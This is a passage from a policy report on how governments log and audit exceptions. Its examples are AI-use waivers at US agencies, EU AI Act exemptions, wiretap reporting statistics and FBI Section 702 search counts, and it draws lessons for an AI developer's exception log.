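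Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to look for changes. Agencies kept 85% of the riskier uses in the top category, downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. The downgrades included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. These figures do not suggest that agencies emptied the top category, but they cover only uses that researchers could match by agency and name.

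Some downgrades are probably right. The two uses that the Energy Department relabelled were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Requiring an appeal process for software that helps staff draft emails would do little to protect anyone's rights. But the same test also exempts tools with much more influence. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

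FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. Employment decisions are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but OPM argued that if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review becomes the basis for the decision. OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had wrongly assumed that all AI in hiring fell under the stricter rules.

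Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates is likely to strongly influence who gets the job. Its influence depends largely on how thoroughly the official reviews the applications. An official with one afternoon to review 500 applications may simply follow the AI's recommendation. If agencies adopt OPM's view, they will not need waivers for these tools.

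### Changes that erase the record

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection, part of the department, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted its earlier entries about the tool's safeguards. The department explained why it downgraded a tool that searches visa records, and it upgraded a screening tool used by airport security staff.

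Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a different route for its licence plate reader. The tool had been operating since September 2025, but ICE now listed it as a pilot and removed all the information about its safeguards, which had previously been marked "in-progress". A real pilot would be exempt from the requirements. ICE did not explain in the inventory why it now classed a tool that had been operating for months as a pilot.

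Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July to high-impact uses with no information about their safeguards. The agencies might have completed the safeguards in time and published the details late, or used the systems for months without the safeguards. Even an accurately updated inventory cannot show which happened unless it records when each safeguard was in place.

### What an empty waiver log can mean

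Suppose two agencies each have 20 high-impact uses in January. By May, one has applied every safeguard to all 20. The other has applied them to only eight, relabelled nine as not high-impact and turned three into pilots. Both can truthfully report that they have granted no waivers and that all their high-impact uses comply. To tell the agencies apart, an auditor would need to find out what happened to each use on the January list.

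| Why an agency might report no waivers | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| It applied every safeguard | Test results, impact assessments and reviewers' comments for a sample of uses |
| It stopped uses that fell short | Technical records of when each system last ran |
| It relabelled uses | Every change of label, with the date, the reason and the official responsible |
| It turned uses into pilots | The chief AI officer's certifications and each pilot's size and end date |
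| It granted waivers but did not publish them | OMB's record of the waiver forms it received |
| It kept running systems without safeguards or waivers | Usage records for systems with safeguards unfinished after April 3 |

Much of this information should already exist, because chief AI officers must keep central records of determinations, pilots and waivers. OMB could publish the number of waiver forms from each agency without collecting anything new. It would also help if every agency gave each AI use a permanent identifier. Some do not, so a use can become untraceable when its name changes.

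Records alone are not enough to determine whether a relabelling was correct. If officials almost never decide against the AI's recommendation, the AI may be the principal basis for their decisions, whatever the label. But the rate of disagreement does not show how carefully officials looked, just as the rate at which users approve a coding agent's actions does not show how carefully they checked them. A reviewer would also need to see whether officials examine the evidence themselves.

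Auditors should also check agencies that report no high-impact uses. The Small Business Administration reported none in April. In September, its inspector general concluded that it needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### Autonomous weapons

The Defense Department has separate rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for "urgent military need", but lawyers must still review the weapon.

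Congress's defence authorisation act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved or deployed, including those that received a waiver. These reports go to the committees, so the public may learn much less about weapons waivers than about waivers for a civilian agency's software.

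A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those protecting a ship or base from incoming missiles, are also exempt. A report listing only approvals and waivers would therefore omit a weapon that the department had wrongly put in one of these categories.

### Exceptions in the EU's AI Act

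The European Union's AI Act, which binds companies as well as governments, is stricter about one police use of AI. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a serious and specific threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in member states that have chosen to allow them in their own law.

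A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Police must also notify the national regulators of each use. Those regulators report annually to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which publishes combined figures.

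The annual reports must include the number of requests the authorities decided and the outcomes. Refusals are useful to an auditor because they give some idea of how closely anyone examines the requests, and OMB does not ask for the equivalent figure on waivers. A report of no uses would still be ambiguous, because the country might not allow the practice at all, or its police might be searching recorded footage, which falls under different rules. The Act treats identification after a short delay as live to make the ban harder to avoid.

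The ban has applied since February 2025. Article 46, which concerns high-risk AI more generally, will matter later, when developers have to show that their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them or putting them into service, a process called conformity assessment. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

Under Article 46, a national regulator can allow a particular system to be used before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. The permission lasts only while the assessment continues. The regulator must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have permission, if they apply for it without undue delay.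 If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

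## What is written down for each wiretap

A US agency that waives a safeguard on its AI has to record its reasons, but not what happened while the safeguard was off. By contrast, American prosecutors have had to report since 1968 how many communications the police intercepted in each wiretap, what the operation cost and how many arrests resulted.

### An exception to a general ban

The Wiretap Act of 1968 bans both private parties and the government from intercepting calls, messages or conversations without authority or consent, according to *Wiretap Reporting 101*, a set of training slides from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. A wiretap order is an exception that frees one law enforcement agency from the ban for one investigation and a limited time.

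An officer has to apply in writing and under oath. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a judge can approve the application only after finding that:

- there is probable cause (reasonable grounds, based on facts) to believe that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit one of the offences the law lists;
- there is probable cause to believe that the wiretap will pick up communications about that offence;
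- normal methods of investigation have failed, or reasonably appear unlikely to succeed or too dangerous to try;
- there is probable cause to believe that the phone or place is connected with the offence, or that the suspect commonly uses it.

A judge can waive the last condition for a "roving" wiretap, for example when a suspect is likely to keep changing phones. The other conditions always apply. They require a much more specific justification than Anthropic's "legitimate business needs" standard, because the applicant has to explain why ordinary investigative methods will not work.

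An order lasts at most 30 days, and the police must stop sooner if they get what they were after. They must also avoid intercepting unrelated conversations as far as they can. To continue, they need an extension of up to another 30 days, and the judge must make the same findings again. The application for an extension must describe what the wiretap has produced so far or explain why it has produced nothing, so the judge knows more than when first granting the order.

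### One order, two reports

Section 2519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets the reporting rules for wiretaps. Suppose a federal judge approves a wiretap in a drug investigation in March 2025 and extends it twice, and the police stop listening at the end of May. In January 2026, the judge reports the order to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles the federal courts' statistics. Judges must also report applications they refused.

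In March 2026 the prosecutor files a separate report, which repeats the information the judge reported and adds what the police intercepted and what resulted. In June the Administrative Office sends Congress a report on all the wiretaps that ended in 2025. If a court convicts two of the suspects that autumn, the prosecutor files a supplement the following March, and the convictions appear in the next annual report.

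| What the record contains | Who reports it | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the judge granted, changed or refused the application | Judge and prosecutor | Frequency, and how often judges refuse |
| Length of the order, and number and length of extensions | Judge and prosecutor | Frequency and intrusion |
| Offence under investigation | Judge and prosecutor | Purpose |
| Officer and agency applying, and who authorised the application | Judge and prosecutor | Responsibility |
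| Kind of order, and the type of device or place | Judge and prosecutor | Intrusion |
| Number of people and communications intercepted | Prosecutor | Intrusion |
| Number of incriminating communications | Prosecutor | Intrusion and results |
| Whether the police met encryption and could read the messages | Prosecutor | Results |
| Staff and other costs | Prosecutor | Cost |
| Arrests, trials and convictions | Prosecutor, with supplements | Results |
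| Requests to exclude the evidence, and their outcomes | Prosecutor, with supplements | Legality |
| How important the wiretap was to the case | Prosecutor | Results, in the prosecutor's own view |

The number of incriminating communications is most useful when an auditor compares it with the total number intercepted. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Reporting Instructions* (2012) define an incriminating communication as one that prosecutors could use as evidence. If the police intercepted 5,000 messages and 50 were incriminating, the other 4,950 roughly measure how much privacy people lost for little benefit to the case.

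The published report barely covers some of the most revealing fields. According to the training slides, it does not summarise how many people the police intercepted or how many defendants asked a court to exclude the evidence. Defendants can ask for this on the grounds that the interception was unlawful, the order was defective or the police did not follow it. The court's decision is therefore the closest thing in the record to an independent judgment of whether a wiretap was proper.

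### The figures for 2025

The table compares the *Wiretap Report 2025* with the *Wiretap Report 2024*, both from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Neither covers foreign-intelligence surveillance, which a separate law governs.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised wiretaps | 2,297 | 1,735 |
| By federal judges | 1,290 | 873 |
| By state judges | 1,007 | 862 |
| Extensions | 1,600 | 1,242 |
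| Average time in operation | 47 days | 47 days |
| Average cost | $80,730 | $92,963 |
| Arrests by the end of the year | 5,463 | 5,633 |
| Convictions by the end of the year | 717 | 503 |
| Authorised wiretaps with no prosecutor's report | 558 | 329 |

Wiretaps fell by 24% and extensions by 22%. Drug offences were the most serious crime under investigation in 51% of the 2025 applications.

Some wiretaps are much longer and more intrusive than the average. A federal judge in California extended the longest one in 2025 ten times, for a total of 330 days. In Hampden, Massachusetts, police intercepted 315,815 messages in 98 days during one drug investigation. An auditor who counted only orders would give that wiretap the same weight as one that picked up a few dozen calls.

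New orders and extensions both averaged 30 days. Since that is the legal maximum, judges must almost always have granted the full period. The law forbids them to authorise more time than the investigation needs, so either nearly every investigation needed the maximum or judges treat it as the default.

The text of the 2025 report does not give the number of applications that judges refused. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reports that judges refused none of the 4,148 wiretaps that police sought in 2015, and takes this as a sign of overwhelming deference to the police. But prosecutors may also hold back weak applications that they expect a judge to refuse. Judges can also change an order before approving it, and a count of how often they did so would help to separate the two explanations.

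### What two filers make visible

Judges and prosecutors file separate reports on each wiretap, so the Administrative Office can tell when one is missing. In 2025, prosecutors failed to supply a usable report in time for 329 of the authorised wiretaps that judges reported, about 19% of the total. The share was much higher in federal courts (249 wiretaps, or 29%) than in state courts (80 wiretaps, or 9%).

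The annual report includes these 329 wiretaps only because judges reported them. The judges' reports show what crimes the police were investigating, but not how many people the police listened to or whether they arrested anyone. The annual report's count of wiretaps is therefore more complete than its figures on intrusion and results.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2021* lists 410 federal and 72 state wiretaps without a prosecutor's report. A missing report does not necessarily mean that a prosecutor broke the law. Some prosecutors delay filing to protect an ongoing investigation, and others file too late or leave out required information. Under the 2012 instructions, federal prosecutors do not have to file their part while it is sealed for security reasons or because of a continuing investigation. The Administrative Office expects the missing details to appear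 in later reports, but the problem recurs.

The two reports are also less independent than they seem. The 2012 instructions allow the prosecutor to fill in the judge's part of the form and send it to the judge to sign. If the prosecutor forgets about an order, the judge may never receive a form, and the order can be missing from both sets of records. Telephone companies' counts have been far higher than the official ones, which is one reason to suspect that orders go unreported.

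An office that had no wiretaps is not supposed to file anything. In 2025, 48 jurisdictions (the federal government, 44 states, the District of Columbia and two territories) had laws allowing wiretaps, but only 25 reported using one. The other 23 may have had no wiretaps or may have failed to report them. The White House's rules on AI waivers are better on this point because an agency without any waivers has to say so publicly.

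### How reporting habits distort trends

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) went from 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025, a drop of 741, while the national total fell by 562. The DEA told the Administrative Office that it had resolved a historic backlog of wiretap cases during 2024 and that the 2025 figure was a return to normal. If so, police use of wiretaps may have changed much less than the national total did.

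Some of the decrease was probably real. The Department of Homeland Security's investigations office reported 23 wiretaps, down from 133, and attributed the drop to factors including government shutdowns, new enforcement priorities and staff losses.

The 2024 totals for these two agencies add up to 1,290, exactly the number of wiretaps that federal judges authorised that year. That would leave none for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or any other federal agency, which is hard to believe. The same calculation for 2025 leaves 434. The record may have credited some agencies' wiretaps to the wrong agency, or the agency figures and the national total may follow different rules. Either way, the DEA's decrease may be smaller than it looks.

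Poor paperwork can also lower the count. The Administrative Office runs quality checks on the forms it receives and leaves out any wiretap whose form fails them. The 2025 report does not give the number excluded. A police force that fills in its forms badly could therefore appear to use fewer wiretaps than one that fills them in well, and the national total could rise only because paperwork improved.

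The checks do not catch every error. In the 2024 report, the average cost of a wiretap fell by 95%, and a footnote explains that wiretaps in Suffolk, New York, had a total reported cost of $4.5 billion the year before. That figure was almost certainly a mistake, since it is about 50 times the reported cost of all wiretaps in 2024 combined, but it was still included in the previous year's average.

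Even without such mistakes, the average cost is a rough figure. Only 804 of the 1,735 wiretaps in 2025 had cost data. Prosecutors can also report the cost of several related wiretaps on one form, as a Florida circuit did with a series that cost $2.2 million, so the average may count some groups of wiretaps as single wiretaps.

Offices might file better reports if they got feedback on their errors. The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021) describes a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which asked judges, prosecutors and outside experts about the wiretap report. State prosecutors told the researchers they had no training in how to file. The study found that the Administrative Office gave no feedback on errors or omissions, and it had no power to penalise anyone who reported badly.

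### Results that arrive later

By the end of 2025, that year's wiretaps had led to the arrest of 5,633 people and the conviction of 503. Many of the cases had not yet reached court, so the resulting figure of 9% understates how often arrests lead to a conviction.

The first count misses many convictions, which prosecutors report later in supplements. In 2025 they reported another 1,217 convictions from wiretaps that had ended in earlier years, more than twice the number from that year's wiretaps. About 570 of them (47%) came from wiretaps that ended in 2024, which raises the 2024 total from the 717 first reported to nearly 1,300, an increase of about 80%. The arrest total for 2024 rose by only about 20%, since arrests usually come sooner than convictions.

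An auditor can compare the 503 convictions in 2025 with the 717 in 2024, because both are early counts. But one large case can shift the result. A single Florida circuit accounted for 281 of the 2024 convictions, more than the difference between the two years.

An exception log for AI would have the same delay. A developer might not learn that a customer had misused an exemption until months after the original entry, so the log would need a way to add outcomes to old entries. The wiretap supplements do this by identifying the original report, so a reader can connect a conviction with the order that led to it.

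### What the record cannot show

Readers cannot judge from the annual report whether a particular order was justified. The report lists the crime under investigation but omits the facts that persuaded the judge and the explanation of why normal methods would not work. Those are in the application, which the judge seals along with the order. A court can unseal them only for good cause. The law requires courts to keep them for at least ten years, so a reviewer with access, though not the public, could check an old decision.

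Convictions are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. The police may have had excellent grounds for a wiretap that produced nothing, and an improper wiretap may still catch a criminal. The prosecutor who assesses how important the wiretap was also has an interest in presenting it as worthwhile.

Emergency wiretaps are even harder to examine. Designated officers can begin listening without an order if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, or if there is an urgent conspiracy involving national security or organised crime. They must have grounds on which a judge could approve the wiretap, and must apply for approval within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop, and the law treats anything they recorded as illegally obtained.

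Neither the law's list of required information nor the 2012 instructions provide a place to mark that a wiretap began as an emergency. An emergency wiretap that a judge later approved looks the same in the record as one that a judge approved in advance. If the officers never applied for approval, nothing would trigger a report. An auditor therefore cannot calculate how often police use the emergency power, how long they take to apply or how often judges refuse them afterwards.

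The record also has no field for mistakes, such as tapping the wrong person's phone. Senator Wyden's office (2026) describes a bill that would make police notify the court when they search the wrong person, house or device under its order. The bill would also require courts to publish basic data online about every surveillance order.

### Counting how often encryption gets in the way

In 2000, Congress added a requirement that prosecutors report whether police encountered encryption during a wiretap and, if so, whether it prevented them from reading the messages.

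This gave both sides of the dispute over encryption a number to argue about. In 2016 the FBI's director, James Comey, was pressing Congress and technology companies to limit encryption, arguing that it was eroding the bureau's ability to gather evidence. The Intercept responded by citing the wiretap report for 2015, in which encryption had been a problem in only about 0.25% of wiretaps.

The answer to the same question was very different in 2025, when police encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them. That is 28% of all authorised wiretaps, or 35% of those with a prosecutor's report. The 35% figure is the better measure because prosecutors supply the answer.

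Advocates of limits on encryption could fairly cite this increase, but it does not show how many investigations failed. The form has a single yes-or-no answer for the whole wiretap, so the police may have been unable to read one app's messages but still heard every phone call. The figure could also understate the problem, because investigators may not seek a wiretap on a service they know they cannot read.

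According to SC Media's *U.S. judiciary to publicly disclose use of hacking tools in wiretaps* (2026), the courts' wiretap report for 2028, due in 2029, will be the first to include how often judges authorise wiretaps that use hacking tools or spyware. The count will cover the interception of live calls and messages, but not cases in which the police hack a device to copy data already stored on it.

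## How counting rules change the reported number

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 governs foreign-intelligence surveillance, which the wiretap report leaves out. Section 702 of the act lets officials search for Americans' communications without a warrant. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million of these searches in 2021 and 7,413 in 2025. Over the same years it changed its software's default settings and its method of counting, so the totals alone do not show how much its staff changed their behaviour.

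### Section 702 and the 2024 reform law

To monitor a suspected foreign agent in the United States, the government normally needs an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges must find probable cause. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes this requirement for foreigners abroad. The court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, and the government then chooses its own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which publishes yearly figures for the US intelligence agencies, put the number of targets in 2025 at about 349,823 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

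The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their messages when they communicate with a target. Staff at the FBI and three other agencies can then search the data for an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search works as an exception, because targeting the same American directly would require an individual court order. ("American" here means "US person", a legal term that includes permanent residents and US companies.)

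A search generally has to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Critics argue that it should also need a warrant, and in February 2025 a federal district court ruled that it usually does. Officials reply that they already hold the data lawfully and often search too early in an investigation to show probable cause.

In April 2024 Congress extended Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also tightened the rules for the FBI:

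- Staff must actively choose to include Section 702 data in a search.
- Before searching for an American, they must write down the facts that justify it.
- A supervisor or FBI lawyer must approve the search in advance, unless it could help with a threat to life or of serious injury.
- The FBI may not search solely for evidence of a crime, with two narrow exceptions.
- The Justice Department must audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days.
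- The FBI must report yearly figures, including some of the reasons for its searches.

Congress postponed the 2026 expiry date for short periods (Guariglia, *The 702 Ultimatum*, 2026). In June, ABC News reported that attempts at another temporary extension had failed (*A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). Expiry does not stop the programme immediately, because the government can keep collecting and searching under an existing court order until that order runs out.

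### One set of searches, several totals

ODNI explains its method with an example of six searches. Three use one of John Doe's email addresses, one uses his other address, and two use Mary Doe's. The official count is three, because ODNI counts each search term once however often staff use it. The three terms belong to two people, so an auditor could accurately report six searches, three terms or two people.

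Counting unique search terms gives a rough idea of how many people the searches affected, although one person may have ten terms, such as a passport number and several email addresses. Counting searches is a better way to measure how often staff used the exception, because a count of unique terms ignores repeat searches, as the privacy group EPIC points out in *New ODNI National Security Transparency Report Reveals Steady Increase in Section 702*. If the FBI searched for one American 200 times by the same email address, those searches would add only one to the total.

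Agencies also use different units for different data. When the National Security Agency (NSA) searches only metadata, such as who contacted whom, it counts every search, so the six searches in the example would count as six. ODNI reports 8,328 of these metadata searches for 2025. It separately reports 7,724 terms that the NSA and two other agencies used or approved for searches that include message contents. The sum of the two figures would have no clear meaning, because one counts searches and the other counts terms.

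Even the 7,724 figure combines two kinds of count. The NSA counts the terms its lawyers have approved, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center count the terms their staff have used. If each agency approved 100 terms and used 80, the NSA would report 100 and the CIA 80. ODNI thinks this makes the combined total slightly too high. Publishing both numbers for each agency would also show how many approved terms were never used.

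The FBI also has a tool that runs many searches at once on a single justification. An analyst might use it to check every number in a terrorist's phone. If a batch has 50 numbers and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans, partly so that the safeguards for Americans apply to the whole batch. This inflates the total, since an analyst who ran the American's number separately would add only one search instead of 50.

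### From 3.4 million searches to 7,413

ODNI first published the FBI's previously secret search figures in 2022, according to Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022). The following year, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022 counted unique search terms instead of all searches, and recalculated the figures for the two previous years. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

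| Year to November | All searches | Unique terms | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 | Huge batches in one investigation; new default from the summer |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 | First full year of the new default; new yearly training |
| 2023 | Not given | 57,094 | Written reasons before a search, from September |
| 2024 | Not given | 5,518 | Reform law, from April |
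| 2025 | Not given | 7,413 | First full year of the reform law |

The new counting method explains little of the fall from 2021 to 2022. The drop is 96.5% from the original 2021 figure to the new 2022 one, 94.0% if both years count all searches, and 96.0% if both count unique terms.

The new method lowered the 2021 figure by only 13% but the 2022 figure by 42%, probably because the huge batches of 2021 contained few repeated terms. No fixed conversion factor would have worked for both years, so ODNI had to go back to the original records.

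Much of the fall occurred because those batches ended. According to ODNI, the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches in early 2021 for possible victims of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of a federal watchdog, attributes almost all of the 3,171,012 searches in the first half of that year to a few batches by one user. The two accounts differ by more than a million searches, but in both, a single investigation made up most of the total.

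The FBI changed its default search settings in the summer of 2021. Until then, a search across several databases included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so many staff searched that data without meaning to. Afterwards, they had to opt in. The FBI ran 223,041 searches in the second half of the year, down 93% from the first half, but that comparison includes the huge batches. Compared with the 2020 half-year average of about 662,000, the drop was about two-thirds. Some of the drop may have come from another rule, introduced in June 2021, that required a lawyer to approve any batch of 100 or more searches.

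The new default was good for privacy because fewer searches reached Americans' messages. That decrease does not show that staff became more careful about whom they looked up. Figures on searches for foreigners could have helped separate the effect of the default from that of any greater care by staff, since the default applied to those searches too. The FBI told the Board that it could not provide them because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff.

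The total fell by 52% between 2022 and 2023, but neither the default nor the counting method changed in that period. Dayton Daily News reported that one possible reason was a new requirement to justify a search before running it. But the FBI introduced this requirement in September 2023, so it applied for at most three months of the reporting year. The training and guidance that began in late 2021 may have mattered more.

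The 90% fall in 2024 is the clearest case of changed behaviour, though nobody has established how much of the fall was desirable. The Board found that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had systematically studied the decline since 2023. The department suggested that staff were put off by long forms and the need for a lawyer's approval, tired of audits, or afraid of punishment for simple mistakes. It also had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through the data instead of searching it, which would not appear in the count and could expose more of an American's messages than a search would.

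Judges on the surveillance court took the decline in searches as a sign in itself that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. The Board's staff were also encouraged, but worried that the FBI was missing threats because agents avoided searches they should have run. The total cannot show whether this was happening, because each search not run lowers it by one, whether the search would have been useful or unnecessary.

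In 2025 the count rose by 34%, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. Batch searches rose much faster, from 673 to 3,486. If those figures use the same unit as the totals, other searches fell by about a fifth, from 4,845 to 3,927. The FBI may therefore have searched for fewer Americans in 2025 even though it reported more searches.

The starting year also affects readers' impressions. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), an official one-page summary, highlights a 94% drop from 2022 to 2025 but does not explain why it happened. The Board starts from 2023 and gets an 87% drop.

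### What a breakdown by reason adds

In April 2024, Congress largely banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, but the number of these searches rose from 114 in that reporting year to 1,081 in the next. The law allows them only when they could help reduce a threat to life or of serious injury, or when the government needs to find information that it must preserve or hand over in a legal case, such as evidence that could help the defendant, which prosecutors have a duty to look for.

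All 1,081 searches in 2025 were for these disclosure duties, and none concerned a threat to life. In 2024, 113 of the 114 searches were for disclosure, and the other took place before the ban. Many of these searches may have helped people the government was prosecuting, but a reader who saw only the total, without the reasons, might conclude that the FBI was ignoring the ban.

The increase may also be smaller than it looks. The FBI runs most of these searches in batches, and its figure of 1,081 includes repeated terms. The year's total of 7,413 counts each term only once, so dividing the first number by the second would not give a valid share. A few large cases could account for most of the searches, and publishing the number of cases would show whether they did. The FBI does report that staff opened the results of 245 of the searches, or 23%.

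The reform law requires two other breakdowns. In 2025 the FBI used about 786 search terms mainly to protect the American concerned, such as a possible victim of hacking, and about 3,934 for Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations. Together they make up about 64% of the year's total. The other 36% is partly because the FBI began recording both reasons only in January 2025, a month into the reporting year, and left out test searches and those where the user was unsure.

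Counting searches by the kind of person involved can reveal a change that is not visible in the total. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, while the total rose by only a third. The FBI told the Board that the likely reasons were operational need and greater familiarity with the rules, but it had not formally studied them.

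### Approval rates at the surveillance court

The surveillance court also rules on individual applications to monitor or search people inside the United States. A letter to Congress from the Department of Justice (2026) includes two official counts of the court's 2025 decisions, which give very different impressions.

| | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
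| What it counts | Proposed applications | Final applications |
| Total | 257 | 254, of which 250 included electronic surveillance |
| Granted without changes | 157 | 242 of the 250 |
| Modified | 82 | 8 of the 250 |
| Denied in part | 15 | None reported |
| Denied in full | 3 | None reported |

The Justice Department reported that the court approved every application for electronic surveillance and changed only 3% of them. The Administrative Office, which counted what the government first proposed, reported that the court changed or at least partly refused 39%.

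The government must send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises concerns, the government can revise or withdraw the application before filing a final version. The counts differ because the Administrative Office includes those changes and withdrawals, while the Justice Department starts with final applications.

Suppose the government proposes 100 applications and the court objects to 30. The government fixes 25, withdraws 5 and files the remaining 95, all of which the court approves. The final approval rate is 100%, even though the court objected to 30% of the proposals. A near-perfect approval rate is therefore weak evidence that judges approve whatever they receive.

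A high rate of changes doesn't prove careful review either. Some of the 82 modifications could have been trivial, and careless government drafts would raise the number. A reviewer would need to see what the court changed. In February 2025, for instance, the court refused the government's first request to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the rules for handling the data did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the rules and the court approved the request in April, so a count of final outcomes alone would show a single approval.

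A refusal can also appear in one report but not in another. ODNI describes a January 2025 decision in which the court found no probable cause and denied an FBI request for electronic surveillance, but the Justice Department's count for that year includes no refusals. The government may have submitted the request in 2024, or may never have filed it as a final application.

### Rules for any log

Whoever keeps an exception log should decide what it will count before counting starts. Showing both how often people use an exception and how many people it affects requires two separate counts. ODNI's latest report gives only the number of unique terms for FBI searches, so readers cannot tell whether staff now search for the same Americans more often. The log should also record changes to default settings. If an AI developer turned on filters by default in an internal tool, unfiltered requests could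 fall sharply without any employee deciding to make fewer.

Whoever publishes the log should include the right denominator. The FBI receives data from only about 3% of Section 702 targets, or roughly 10,700 in 2024 and 10,600 in 2025. Its searches for Americans rose by 36% per target in that group. They rose by only 12% per target across all Section 702 targets, whose number grew by a fifth, but the FBI cannot search most of that data. Even the count of targets whose data the FBI receives measures only the size of the pool being searched. To calculate the share of searches that concern Americans, a reader would need the total number of searches the FBI ran in Section 702 data.

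A log should report requests that reviewers changed or refused and those that applicants withdrew, along with the approvals. ODNI already does much of this for officials' requests to learn the name of an American whose identity is hidden in an intelligence report. It publishes how many requests were received, approved, denied, withdrawn and still pending, but it counts a request as approved even if the agency refused part of it. ODNI's figures on FBI searches do not include how many a supervisor or lawyer turned down.

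When the method changes, or someone finds an error, whoever keeps the log should restate the figures for earlier years. ODNI's report for 2025 states that its counting method "does not change", although it later describes the FBI's switch to unique terms. Correcting errors can also change the reported trend considerably. ODNI had already updated its published figures for the intelligence agencies other than the FBI once, and until 2022 they showed the number of search terms falling by 4% between 2018 and 2019, from 9,707 to 9,299. After the NSA corrected further errors, they showed a 34% fall, from 13,892 to 9,222.

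Such corrections are possible only if someone has kept the original records. The FBI could recount its searches for 2020 and 2021, but it could not tell the Board how many it had run in batches before 2024. An AI developer that kept only its yearly totals could not recalculate them if it later switched from counting exempt customers to counting exempt requests.

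## Judging whether each exception was justified

To find out how many exceptions were proper, a reviewer has to compare each one with its justification standard, because even an accurate count doesn't show this. The FBI's searches for Americans under Section 702 are a well-documented example, because the 2024 reform law required the Justice Department to audit them and required its inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, to report on how well the FBI followed the rules.

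### The standard, the reason and the reviewer

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) explains the three parts of the rule that a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search so that it does not pull in other material unnecessarily. If an agent finds an American's phone number among a suspected spy's contacts, a search for that number might meet all three conditions. A search for everyone with the same surname would be too broad, and a search to vet a job applicant with no known foreign link would lack the specific facts required.

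An AI developer could break down a vague standard such as "legitimate business needs" in a similar way. It could ask what the customer is trying to do, what evidence shows that the work is real, and why the work needs a model without its usual filter.

A reviewer also needs to know the agent's reason at the time of the search. The FBI took five years to find a reliable way to record it. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the bureau did not adequately document its reasons for searching for information about Americans. The FBI then let staff choose a reason from a menu, but in 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice explained much about any particular search. From autumn 2021 staff had to write out the facts behind a search before opening the results. Some found ways to read the results without doing so, and since September 2023 staff have had to enter the reason before running the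 search.

This order matters because someone who has already seen the results can write a reason to fit them. Staff do not have to write a reason when they search for foreigners, and they may not remember why they ran a search when a reviewer asks weeks or months later.

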